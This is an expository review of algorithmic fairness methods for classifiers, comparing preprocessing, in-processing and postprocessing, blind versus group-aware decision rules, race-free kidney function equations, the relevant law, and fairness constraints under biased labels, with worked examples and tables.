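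Fairness methods used before or during training produced the most accurate underlying model on three of the five census tasks with four groups. For commuting time and employment, that model was trained on features altered by the correlation remover. For moving house, it came from the grid search. Ordinary training produced the most accurate model for income and health insurance. All five models used gradient boosting.

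Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may benefit from their longer computing time, and they cite research in which constraints helped models generalize. Chance could also explain the result. The comparison included six kinds of gradient boosting model, and if most were about equally good, one trained with a fairness method would often come first. Either way, the result supports imposing the fairness criterion on the decisions, but it doesn't show how best to train the model that produces the scores.

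The 11 settings also have limited variety, since ten come from the same survey. Some left the fairness methods little to correct. With two groups, the best unconstrained model had error-rate gaps below 10 points on every census task except income, and below 1 point on two of them. On income, the largest gap was 38 points with four groups and 16 with two. The medical dataset was the only small one, and its confidence intervals were wide.

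Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds and measured performance only by accuracy. Their thresholds also require knowing each person's race at the time of the decision, a requirement the next section examines. Hardt co-invented the postprocessing method that performed best, but Cruz had helped develop FairGBM, which it outperformed.

### When thresholds are enough

Theory had predicted this result for scores close to the true risk. Hardt and colleagues proved that postprocessing such a score is nearly as accurate as any other way of satisfying equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt think gradient boosting probably produces close enough scores on the tabular datasets they used, but nobody can check this directly because the true risks are unknown.

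Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which postprocessing fails. In one, half of all people have the outcome, and the model's only inputs are a person's group and one feature, X, each coded 1 or 0. Suppose the group matches the outcome for 90% of people and X matches it for 80%. Among people with the same outcome, X is unrelated to the group.

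| Group | X | Share of people | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 13% | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 13% | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 3% |

A training procedure that only minimizes mistakes would give a positive prediction to everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. This is 90% accurate, but the predictions depend only on group, so postprocessing can only give everyone in a group the same chance of a positive decision. Equalized odds then requires that chance to be the same in both groups, which lowers accuracy to 50%. A model that predicted from X alone would satisfy equalized odds with 80% accuracy.

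Postprocessing fails here because the yes-or-no predictions contain no information about X. If the developer instead has the probabilities in the table, cutoffs of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0 select exactly the people with X = 1, and accuracy is 80%. Islam and colleagues gave their version of Hardt and colleagues' method yes-or-no predictions, the kind of input that makes postprocessing fail here.

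In Woodworth and colleagues' other example, scores don't help. The model can use only one input, as in the earlier example with two features. Ordinary training produces a model that uses the group, while a constraint during training would make the model use X.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, developers must consider the fairness criterion during training. Cruz and Hardt found no case among their 11,000 models where this was necessary, but they acknowledge that scores may be further from the true risks in smaller datasets. Logistic regression, which Islam and colleagues used, is also more likely than gradient boosting to miss patterns in the data.

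### The same optimum from every stage

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that all three stages can in principle lead to the same optimal decisions. They derived the most accurate classifier for a given amount of allowed disparity under demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates and equalized odds, then designed a method for each stage that aims for that classifier.

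Under demographic parity, the lender's optimal cutoffs are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. The lender can reach these cutoffs in three ways.

| Stage | Change for group A | Change for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Resample to get 1.5 times as many defaulters per repayer | Resample to get 1.5 times as many repayers per defaulter |
| During training | Count lending to a defaulter as 1.5 times as bad as refusing a repayer | Count refusing a repayer as 1.5 times as bad as lending to a defaulter |
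| After training | Cutoff of 0.6 | Cutoff of 0.4 |

In group A, for instance, resampling turns a 60% chance of repayment into 50%, so a model trained on the new data puts the same applicants at its ordinary 50% cutoff. With every method, the borderline applicants are those whose true chance of repayment is 60% in group A or 40% in group B. The lender still has to choose among them by lottery, and accuracy is 66%.

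However, only the decisions are the same. Resampling and unequal costs miscalibrate the scores, as reweighing did, so postprocessing is still better for calibration even if the stages tie on accuracy.

The proof also assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities. With limited data, each method has to estimate them or learn them indirectly, so some methods may get closer to the optimum than others, and experiments are still needed to find out which.

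Zeng and colleagues also proved that the trade-off between error and disparity is convex, so each further reduction in disparity of the same size lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. When scores are spread out, the first decisions to change are for people with scores near 0.5, for whom either decision is almost equally likely to be correct. Later changes affect people whose outcomes are easier to predict.

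### Combining stages

If different stages lead to the same optimum, combining them should add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) supports this for outcomes with more than two categories. It presents in-processing and postprocessing versions of a method called OptFair, neither of which uses group membership when making predictions. Zhang and colleagues proved that both versions approach the best possible trade-off, given enough data and successful optimization.

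They tried combining the two versions on census income data and on ENEM, a dataset from a Brazilian school exam. They trained each model with the constraint until its disparity fell below a chosen level, then switched to postprocessing. For demographic parity, they tried levels of 0.10 and 0.05. For equalized odds, they used 0.15 and 0.10 on the exam data and 0.20 and 0.15 on the income data. The combinations sometimes did slightly better, but their results generally fell between those of the two versions alone.

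A larger trial, *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022), had been more favourable to combinations. It tested nine fairness methods separately and in 50 combinations, using logistic regression on four datasets. Across seven measures, group gaps were below one percentage point 2% of the time without any fairness method and 12% of the time with three. But average accuracy fell with each added method, and three methods did worse than two in 75% of comparisons of accuracy and F1 score (the harmonic mean of the positive predictive value and the true positive rate). Across all nine of the paper's fairness measures, three methods were no more likely to improve on two than to do worse.

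F1 scores fell more for the disadvantaged groups. Their average dropped from 63% with no fairness methods to 49% with three, while the advantaged groups' average dropped from 69% to 61%. Gaps between groups often narrowed because the models made more mistakes. On the Adult dataset, 13 methods or combinations narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but 10 of them raised that rate for men, women or both.

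Ghai and colleagues used default settings and combined methods that target different criteria, so they didn't compare accuracy at the same allowed level of unfairness. Zhang and colleagues' later experiment avoids the mismatch in criteria by using the same one at both stages.

Another reason to combine stages is that a model that satisfies a constraint on its training data will usually violate it somewhat on new people. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend training with an approximate constraint on one part of the data and using the rest to correct the remaining violation. The correction makes the model fairer on new data, which can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

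### Preparing a score for later adjustment

Postprocessing also lets a developer change the slack without retraining, such as when a regulator tightens its requirements. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) try to keep this advantage and improve the trade-off by training the model for later thresholding.

Sakata and Fukuchi's method, GFB, is based on what happens when a developer relaxes demographic parity. Some decisions return to what they would be without the constraint, and these are about people whose scores lie between the ordinary cutoff of 0.5 and their group's cutoff under exact parity. Reversing the decision about a person with true probability r raises the expected number of correct decisions by |2r − 1|. For the lender's applicants at 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, the gain is 0.2 each. The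 gain is larger for people further from 0.5, so GFB transforms the features to move the scores of people between the two cutoffs closer to the exact-parity cutoff, while also training the model to predict accurately.

The shift that increases the gain from relaxing the constraint also lowers accuracy at exact parity, because the constraint then reverses decisions that were more likely to be correct. A larger gain therefore does not by itself mean a better trade-off, and the case for GFB depends on its experimental results.

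Sakata and Fukuchi compared it with four methods, including FairBayes, a thresholding method from Zeng and colleagues. They scored each method by hypervolume, the area its results cover on a graph of accuracy and demographic disparity. A larger area means better combinations of the two. The results for the two tabular datasets, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

| Method | How the developer changes the slack | Adult | COMPAS |
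|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | Retrain the model | 0.724 | 0.819 |
| FairBiNN | Retrain the model | 0.755 | 0.841 |
| YOTO | Change an input to the trained model | 0.649 | 0.644 |
| FairBayes | Change the cutoffs | 0.785 | 0.760 |
| GFB | Change the cutoffs | 0.801 | 0.816 |

GFB did better than FairBayes on both Adult and COMPAS, but the difference on Adult was only 0.016, while the standard deviation between runs was about 0.04 for each method. The difference on COMPAS was 0.057, with standard deviations of 0.038 for GFB and 0.084 for FairBayes. GFB's advantage was clearer on one of two image datasets, CelebA. This would be expected if ordinary scores are already close to the true risks in large tables, leaving a better training method little to improve.

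On Adult, plain thresholding with FairBayes beat both methods that require retraining, but it lost to both on COMPAS, a much smaller dataset. Hypervolume also rewards a method for a few very good results even if its others are poor, so Sakata and Fukuchi used a second measure that penalizes poor results. On that measure, FairBayes beat both retraining methods on all four datasets.

Postprocessing can achieve optimal accuracy under equalized odds if the scores are accurate enough, so Sakata and Fukuchi's claim that it can't, for which they cite Woodworth and colleagues, is too strong. Their own experiments test only demographic parity. Neither 2026 study replicates Cruz and Hardt's experiment, because Sakata and Fukuchi did not unprocess the competing models and Zhang and colleagues left out methods that use group membership.

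### How the choice of dataset changes the ranking

Most of these studies use a few familiar datasets. To test how much that matters, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets. The datasets have between 118 and 3.2 million records each, and nearly 60% of them come from the United States. Many record more than one sensitive attribute, such as sex and race, which gave 136 combinations of dataset and attribute. Simson and colleagues ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each combination, with five random splits of the data, producing 5,440 models in total.

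No method was consistently best. Learned representations, the grid search version of the reductions method and adversarial removal tended to rank well, but their rankings varied considerably across datasets. Many interventions changed a performance or fairness measure by no more than 0.01. Learned representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

To find out why the results varied, Simson and colleagues trained random forests to predict each method's effect from the dataset's characteristics. How well the other features revealed group membership was important for predicting every method's effect on equalized odds. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. A ranking from Adult may therefore be a poor guide to, for example, a dataset whose features reveal much less about group membership.

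These unstable rankings don't contradict Cruz and Hardt's result, because FairGround's experiment ranks methods on performance and fairness separately, so a method can rank well on fairness by sacrificing more accuracy. That may be why learned representations ranked well there but did badly in Cruz and Hardt's comparison at equal slack. The FairGround experiment also applied thresholds only to logistic regression. Repeating the unprocessing comparison on FairGround's 136 combinations would test Cruz and Hardt's result on many more small datasets, where it is most likely to fail.

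## The cost of leaving group membership out

Group-specific thresholds did well in the comparisons of accuracy, but a lender can use them only if it knows each applicant's group and is allowed to act on it. Sometimes the law or the lender's own policy forbids this, and sometimes nobody has recorded the group. If the prediction leaves out group membership, the score can be wrong for everyone in a group. Even when the score is right, a lender that can't use group membership in its decisions has to give up more accuracy to satisfy a fairness criterion.

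### Dropping the group from the score

The hypothetical lender's original scores would lose no accuracy or calibration if the model didn't use group membership, because people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. Other scores do lose some, because people with the same features can have different risks in different groups. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients in each of two groups and estimates their risk of a disease from one blood test.

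| Test result | Patients in each group | Actual risk in A | Actual risk in B | Score that ignores the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| High | 200 | 30% | 40% | 35% |

The score that ignores the group is globally calibrated, but it is 5 percentage points too high for everyone in group A and 5 points too low for everyone in group B. The Brier score rises by only 0.0025, and the AUC within each group doesn't change.

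The harm depends on the clinic's cutoff. If the clinic treats everyone with a risk above 25%, it treats the same patients, those with high test results, whether or not it uses group membership. If the cutoff is 18%, a clinic that uses group membership also treats the 800 patients in group B with low results, who have a 20% risk. A clinic that ignores group membership leaves them untreated, and 160 of them will get the disease. Under the utility in the threshold theorem, treating someone with risk r has a benefit of r − 0.18, so leaving these patients untreated lowers the total benefit by 0.02 units each, from 84 units to 68.

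### Kidney function without race

The cost of leaving out group membership has been measured in kidney medicine. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is cumbersome, so laboratories estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The standard American equation from 2009 also used age, sex and race, and multiplied the estimate for Black patients by about 1.16.

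Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) objected that race is a social construct, not a biological one, and fitted new equations without it in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. They developed the creatinine equation on 8,254 people from 10 studies, 31.5% of them Black. They then compared the old and new equations with measured GFR in 4,050 people from 12 other studies, 14.3% of them Black. The table gives the median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

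| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation without its race adjustment | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2009 equation was already biased, mostly for Black participants. Deleting its race adjustment replaced an overestimate for them with a larger underestimate. Refitting the equation halved that underestimate but made the estimates for everyone else too high. The difference between the groups' errors was 3.2 units with the adjustment, 7.6 after the deletion and 7.5 after the refit. Like the clinic's score, the refit spread the error across both groups while barely narrowing the difference.

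Overestimating kidney function can delay a referral to a specialist or a place on a transplant list, while underestimating it can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or too small a dose of a drug. Inker and colleagues projected that the new creatinine equation would raise the estimated prevalence of chronic kidney disease among Black Americans and either lower it or keep it about the same among others.

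Adding a second blood marker, the protein cystatin C, reduced the difference more. Equations without race that used both markers were more accurate than those that used either alone, and their errors differed less between groups. Pleiss and colleagues had recommended the same remedy, better features, for COMPAS.

A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the 2021 creatinine equation. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, the task force weighed six considerations, including agreement with measured GFR, consequences for care and patient-centredness. It could therefore prefer an equation that was less accurate for some patients.

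Later evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that bias varied considerably between studies. Creatinine equations with a race term tended to overestimate GFR in Black people. In one study, removing the race coefficient from the 2009 equation without refitting made the equation underestimate GFR by an average of 12.3 units, but the confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 20.1.

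*Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* followed adults in England with moderate kidney disease. The 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black people than for white people, while equations with cystatin C showed no evidence of a difference between ethnic groups. Yet removing the race adjustment from the older equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy for Black people. That adjustment was estimated from American data and may not suit Black patients in England, though a non-significant result doesn't prove it is useless.

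### Miscalibrated scores and unchanged decisions

A score that leaves out group membership can be clearly miscalibrated within groups and still lead to nearly the same decisions as one that includes it. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2024) studied models for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. As a benchmark, they used predictions from models that include race, then averaged race out of those predictions. The results were substantially miscalibrated across racial and ethnic groups, but at least 95% of patients would have received the same decision as under the benchmark.

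The remaining patients had risks close to the cutoff, where treatment is little better than no treatment, so the total benefit of including race was smaller than one would expect from the miscalibration. The clinic with a cutoff of 18% fares much worse because 40% of its patients have a risk of exactly 20%. Coots and colleagues also found that race could matter more when doctors use the predictions to ration care.

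### The best decision rule when the group is unknown

A lender who wants equal approval rates but can't use group membership has to work with the probability of membership. Let r(x) be the chance that an applicant with features x repays, and a(x) the chance that the applicant belongs to group A. For two groups of equal size, the most accurate rule under demographic parity approves the applicant if

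r(x) > 0.5 + k × (2a(x) − 1),

where the lender makes k just large enough to close the approval gap.

The formula balances two effects of each approval. Approving an applicant raises the expected number of correct decisions by 2r(x) − 1. It also widens the gap in favour of group A in proportion to 2a(x) − 1, which is negative for people who probably belong to group B. If the lender knows the group, a(x) is always 1 or 0, and the formula gives the familiar pair of cutoffs, which are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B when k = 0.1.

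If the original score is the lender's only information, this rule fails completely. Of the 500 applicants with a score of 0.8, 400 belong to group A, and at every other score the chance of belonging to A also equals the score. Favouring likely repayers therefore favours likely members of group A to the same extent, and every rule with equal approval rates is right 50% of the time.

Now suppose the lender also knows who subscribes to a certain magazine. In group B, 80% subscribe, compared with 20% in group A. Among people with the same group and score, subscribers repay no more often than others. The subscription doesn't help predict repayment once the lender knows the score, but it helps identify the group.

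| What the lender knows | Who gets a loan under demographic parity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Score and group | 0.8 and one in three at 0.6 in A; 0.6, 0.8 and two in three at 0.4 in B | 66% |
| Score and subscription | Everyone at 0.8; only subscribers at 0.4 and 0.6 | 64.4% |
| Score only | Any selection with equal approval rates | 50% |

Using magazine subscriptions recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the lender misjudges people who don't resemble their group. It rejects 40 group B applicants with a score of 0.6 because they don't subscribe, and lends to 40 group A applicants with a score of 0.4 because they do. A lender who knew everyone's group would have made the opposite decision about all 80.

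### Short-haired women and long-haired men

Lipton and colleagues proved that a lending rule that ignores group membership can never be more accurate than one that sets a separate threshold for each group, if both approve the same share of each group. Separate thresholds approve the people in each group who are most likely to repay. A rule that ignores membership either approves the same people or replaces some of them with people who are less likely to repay.

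In 2017, Lipton and colleagues illustrated the effects of leaving group membership out with 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past employers had hired on work experience alone. Men had an average of 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. The researchers applied an in-processing method that used sex during training but not in the finished model. It nearly equalized men's and women's hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, while some long-haired men with less experience gained jobs.

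A second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost equal rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. Features such as country and research interests predicted sex poorly (AUC 0.59). The constraint still changed 43 test applicants from admission to rejection, including 5 women.

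*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a rule would favor applicants in human–computer interaction, which more women have historically chosen, over applicants in machine learning. A measure intended to help women would therefore leave a woman who wanted to enter the male-dominated field of machine learning worse off.

Group-specific thresholds avoid this because they preserve the ranking within each group. A developer can also restrict them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a favourable decision. Lipton and colleagues compared thresholds with the in-processing method on five public datasets, with sex or marital status as the group variable. The table gives one group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other's, so 100% means demographic parity.

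| Prediction | No constraint | Blind model, constrained during training | Thresholds at the blind model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The comparison overstates how much is lost by leaving group membership out. The in-processing method only approximates the constraint, and it made the disparity slightly worse on the income and credit data. Its accuracy on the credit data also fell from 82% to 74%, which allowed the thresholds a large loss of accuracy. To separate the effect of leaving group membership out from the weakness of one method, we would need a comparison with the best possible rule that doesn't use group membership.

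### How much accuracy blindness costs

Hou and Zhang (2024) made that comparison for equal opportunity in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*. The equal opportunity gap is measured only among people with the outcome, so the best blind rule uses the probability of group membership among them.

The study simulated two groups whose five features differed, and calculated the lowest error any rule could achieve. It also trained a model on 1,000 records, adjusted the model's decisions using another 1,000, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

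| Permitted gap in true positive rates | Lowest possible error, group known | Lowest possible error, group unknown | Error achieved, group known | Error achieved, group unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 15.5% | 21.7% | 17.0% | 25.3% |
| 8 points | 16.1% | 26.3% | 18.3% | 31.2% |

Tightening the constraint from 20 points to 8 adds 0.6 points to the lowest possible error if the group is known and 4.6 points if it isn't. Part of the difference in each row arises because group membership helps to predict the outcome even without a fairness constraint. The achieved errors also include a safety margin. Hou and Zhang's method aims to keep the gap below the limit in at least 95% of repetitions, so its average gap was only about half of the permitted 8 points. Competing methods that aimed to meet the limit on average often exceeded it.

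The theory explains why a blind model also has more trouble learning from limited data: the size of the shift in the decision rule, k in the lender's formula, multiplies several estimation errors. When the group is known, k stays below a fixed bound however strict the constraint. When it is unknown, k can grow in proportion to 1/slack, so halving the slack can double k. The lender needs a k of about 0.1 when it knows the group, about 0.14 with the magazine and 0.5 with the score alone. A blind model must also estimate group membership, and k magnifies the errors in those estimates. If the slack is too small for the amount of data, a blind model that reliably satisfies the constraint may lose a fixed amount of accuracy even compared with the best fair blind rule.

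On the Adult dataset, by contrast, leaving sex out of the decision rule made almost no difference to accuracy. With a permitted gap of 4 points between the sexes, the error was 15.1% whether or not the rule used sex. With a permitted gap of 10 points, it was 15.0% in both cases. This is likely because Adult records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a model that isn't given sex can usually infer it for married people. The small change in error suggests that the constraint also required little adjustment. A developer can't assume that the result will carry over to data that reveal less about the group.

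### Postprocessing without group labels

The methods for applying a blind rule to a finished model need group labels while the developer sets them up, but not when somebody makes a decision. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, describe one that works in three steps:

1. Train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict group membership, both without a fairness constraint.
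2. Use a linear program to find how much weight each group's membership probability must have for the decisions to satisfy the constraint.
3. For each new person, add the weighted probabilities to the expected cost of each decision, then choose the decision with the lowest total.

For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the second model has to predict combinations of group and outcome. It is needed even when everyone's group is known, because the outcome is not yet known. The method also handles outcomes with more than two categories.

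The fairness guarantee depends on multicalibrated membership estimates. If only half of the people given a 70% chance of belonging to group A actually belong to it, the method will mismeasure the gap it is meant to close. An inaccurate outcome model mainly reduces accuracy, and Xian and Zhao show that this loss grows as the slack shrinks.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the optimal rule to people who belong to several groups at once. Two sexes and four racial groups, for example, make eight combinations, and the rule moves a person's threshold by a weighted sum of the probabilities that they belong to each one.

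Predictions of a quantity, such as income, need a different approach because demographic parity then applies to the entire distribution of predictions. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) restricts predictions to a grid of values and makes each value about equally common in every group. Given good models of the outcome and of group membership, the adjustment needs only people's features, not their outcomes or groups, and can process them one at a time without storing them. A finer grid allows more precise predictions but adds constraints.

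Organizations that have already validated a model may also want to change as few of its decisions as possible. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, train a network that rescales each score, with a penalty for unnecessary changes and an adversary trained to predict the group from the rescaled score. They applied it to logistic regression on the Law School and COMPAS datasets, with race as the group variable and demographic parity as the goal. At similar accuracy and fairness, their method changed fewer predictions than the competing methods. It balanced accuracy and fairness better than Xian and Zhao's blind method on Law School and about as well on COMPAS. The version of Xian and Zhao's method that uses race at decision time did better than both on each dataset.

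### What the law allows

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which includes basing a decision on race or sex, or deliberately using a proxy for either. Disparate impact is an unjustified adverse effect of a practice that appears neutral. A 1991 amendment forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't use group-specific thresholds to correct a test's disparate impact.

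In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court also limited an employer's freedom to discard test results because of racial differences in them. The ruling left more room for designing a fair test in advance, and Lipton and colleagues think using group labels only during training is consistent with that approach. In 2023, the court ended race-conscious admissions at US colleges, and Hou and Zhang cite that decision as a reason to study blind methods.

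Two developments in 2025 made group-specific treatment riskier for US employers and reduced federal pressure to correct unequal outcomes. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group face no higher burden of proof under Title VII than anyone else. An executive order in April directed federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement, although it could not remove disparate-impact liability from the statute.

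A blind rule may still be unlawful. Lipton and colleagues argue that if a model can reproduce group-specific thresholds from features that fully reveal the group, it should be as suspect as one that uses the group openly. They also warn that blind methods give developers a reason to add features that reveal the group but don't help predict the outcome, like the magazine subscription in the lender example.

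As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must follow several safeguards, including deleting the data once they have corrected the bias. The provision can help a developer train a constrained model or check a group predictor, but it doesn't authorize a lender to set different cutoffs for different ethnic groups.

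## When recorded outcomes are biased or the measured cost is near zero

Nearly all the accuracy losses so far were measured by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes. If those records are biased, a fairness constraint can lower measured accuracy while improving decisions. Label bias means the recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group, as when arrest records are used to measure crime. Selection bias means the people in the data don't represent their group, for example because its successful members are missing.

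### An employer with biased records

Suppose an employer wants to predict which applicants will do a job well. It has records on 1,000 past workers from each of two groups, A and B, who all took the same test. The test is equally informative about both groups, but managers rated half of group B's good workers as poor.

| Group and test result | Workers | Actually good | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
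| A, passed | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| A, failed | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| B, passed | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| B, failed | 500 | 100 | 50 |

A model trained on these ratings, with group membership as an input, gives people in group B a score of 0.4 if they passed and 0.1 if they failed. The model's scores are perfectly calibrated to the ratings within each group, but in group B, 80% of the people who passed and 20% of those who failed are actually good workers. Checking the model against the ratings would not reveal the problem. Its Brier score on the ratings is 0.160 in group A and 0.165 in group B, but its Brier score on the true outcomes in group B is 0.245.

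With a cutoff of 0.5, the employer hires everyone in group A who passes the test and nobody in group B. Now suppose it imposes equal opportunity, measured on the ratings. In each group, 80% of the workers rated good passed the test, so hiring everyone who passes satisfies the constraint. Of the rules that satisfy it, this one is also the most accurate on the ratings.

| Rule | Accuracy on the ratings | Accuracy on true outcomes |
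|---|---|---|
| No constraint: hire only those in A who pass | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity: hire everyone who passes | 72.5% | 80% |

The constraint appears to cost 5 percentage points of accuracy but actually gains 15.

That conclusion depends on knowing that the managers were wrong. If their ratings were right, and only 40% of the people in group B who passed were good workers, the file would contain the same ratings and the constraint would really lower accuracy by 5 points. Hiring the people in group B who pass improves accuracy if more than half of them are good workers, which is the case if the managers overlooked more than 20% of the good ones. The file doesn't show how many they overlooked.

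### When a constraint recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied when a fairness constraint can correct for biased training data. In their model, the most accurate rule selects the same share of each group and is wrong with the same probability η for everyone, so the groups have equal base rates. The training data misrepresent group B, either because some of its members are missing or because a share ν of its positive outcomes are recorded as negative. They proved that, under certain conditions, among the rules that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, the one with the fewest errors on that data is also the most accurate for the true outcomes.

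The reason is that the bias affects people with a positive outcome at random. It reduces their number but doesn't change the share of them whom the best rule selects, so that rule still has equal true positive rates in the biased data. If label bias is the only problem and group B makes up a share r of the population, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

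For the employer, r is 0.5, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.5, so the left side is 0.2 and the condition holds. If the managers had overlooked more than three quarters of group B's good workers, the condition would fail, and the constrained model would reject everyone in both groups. Recovery is easier when the disadvantaged group is smaller, because the accurate records on the larger group have more influence. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, equal opportunity works no matter how severe either bias is, as long as some positive outcomes remain in the records.

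Other constraints are less reliable. Equalized odds would rule out the employer's best rule, because 40% of the workers rated poor in group B passed the test, compared with 20% in group A. Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the data. If half of group B's successes are absent, a perfect rule that selects half of each true population selects only a third of group B's recorded members. Blum and Stangl describe demographic parity as inadequate under label bias too, but it would work for the employer, since wrong ratings don't change how many people pass the test.

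Reweighting can also work. If the employer counts every good rating in group B three times, both groups have the same weighted base rate, and the model again selects everyone who passes. But label bias and selection bias can cancel out in the base rate. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, half of group B's successes are mislabelled and two thirds of its failures are missing, so the recorded base rate is still correct and reweighting changes nothing.

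These results assume unlimited data as well as equal base rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends them to arbitrary data distributions, but still requires that the most accurate available classifier be fair on the true data.

### Simulated label and selection bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the idea by simulation because real datasets rarely include both the biased and the correct outcomes. They used synthetic data and the COMPAS data, whose recidivism records they treated as correct before adding errors that depended on group membership. In the main COMPAS experiment, they first dropped some records so that both groups had the same base rate.

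They compared an ordinary classifier with three methods that target demographic parity: a penalty during training, reweighing, and a new method that also applies the penalty to additional people whose outcomes are unknown. They averaged weighted F1 scores over ten datasets or random splits. The fairer classifiers sometimes showed the usual trade-off, performing worse than the ordinary classifier when scored against the biased labels. They performed better than it when scored against the correct labels, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more label bias.

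The result changed when Wick and colleagues kept the original difference in base rates in the COMPAS data. The fairness methods then reduced performance even on the correct labels when there was little label bias, and helped only when the bias was severe enough. Their effect on true accuracy therefore depended on how much of the recorded difference between groups was an error, as it does for the employer.

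A further experiment fixed label bias at 20% and added selection bias only to the training data. The ordinary classifier was unfair to the disadvantaged group, while reweighing and the training penalty overcorrected and were unfair to the other group. Both errors lowered performance. The method that used data on additional people avoided both errors because those people came from an unbiased sample. One NeurIPS (2019) reviewer called this assumption a critical limitation because it isn't obvious where a developer would find such a sample. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas but said in its published decision that the experimental validation was lacking.

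*How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these experiments and concluded that reweighing corrects selection bias but not label bias. Blum and Stangl had proved that their form of reweighting can correct either bias alone. A developer therefore needs to know how the data are biased before choosing a correction.

### Accuracy in a fairer world

Another approach is to measure accuracy in a hypothetical world without the bias. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that such a world always exists for equal opportunity in their model. They assume that recorded outcomes are correct but that the features separate qualified from unqualified people less clearly in the disadvantaged group.

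In one example, qualified people average 4 on an exam in both the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cutoffs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which reject 2.3% and 6.7% of their qualified members. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 2 equalizes these rates. The next table gives the effect on that group's overall error rate.

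| Cutoff for the disadvantaged group | Error on the given data | Error in the ideal world |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| 2, equal opportunity | 9.1% | 2.3% |

In the ideal world, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group also average 0, so the test works equally well for everyone and a cutoff of 2 is best. But a school that uses the lower cutoff today would still admit more unqualified people, because the real test hasn't changed. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that many ideal worlds can satisfy their conditions, and suggest choosing one close to the observed data. So a measured loss can be real even if such a world exists. They also show, more practically, that a new feature makes the outcomes easier to separate exactly when it adds information about them beyond the existing features.

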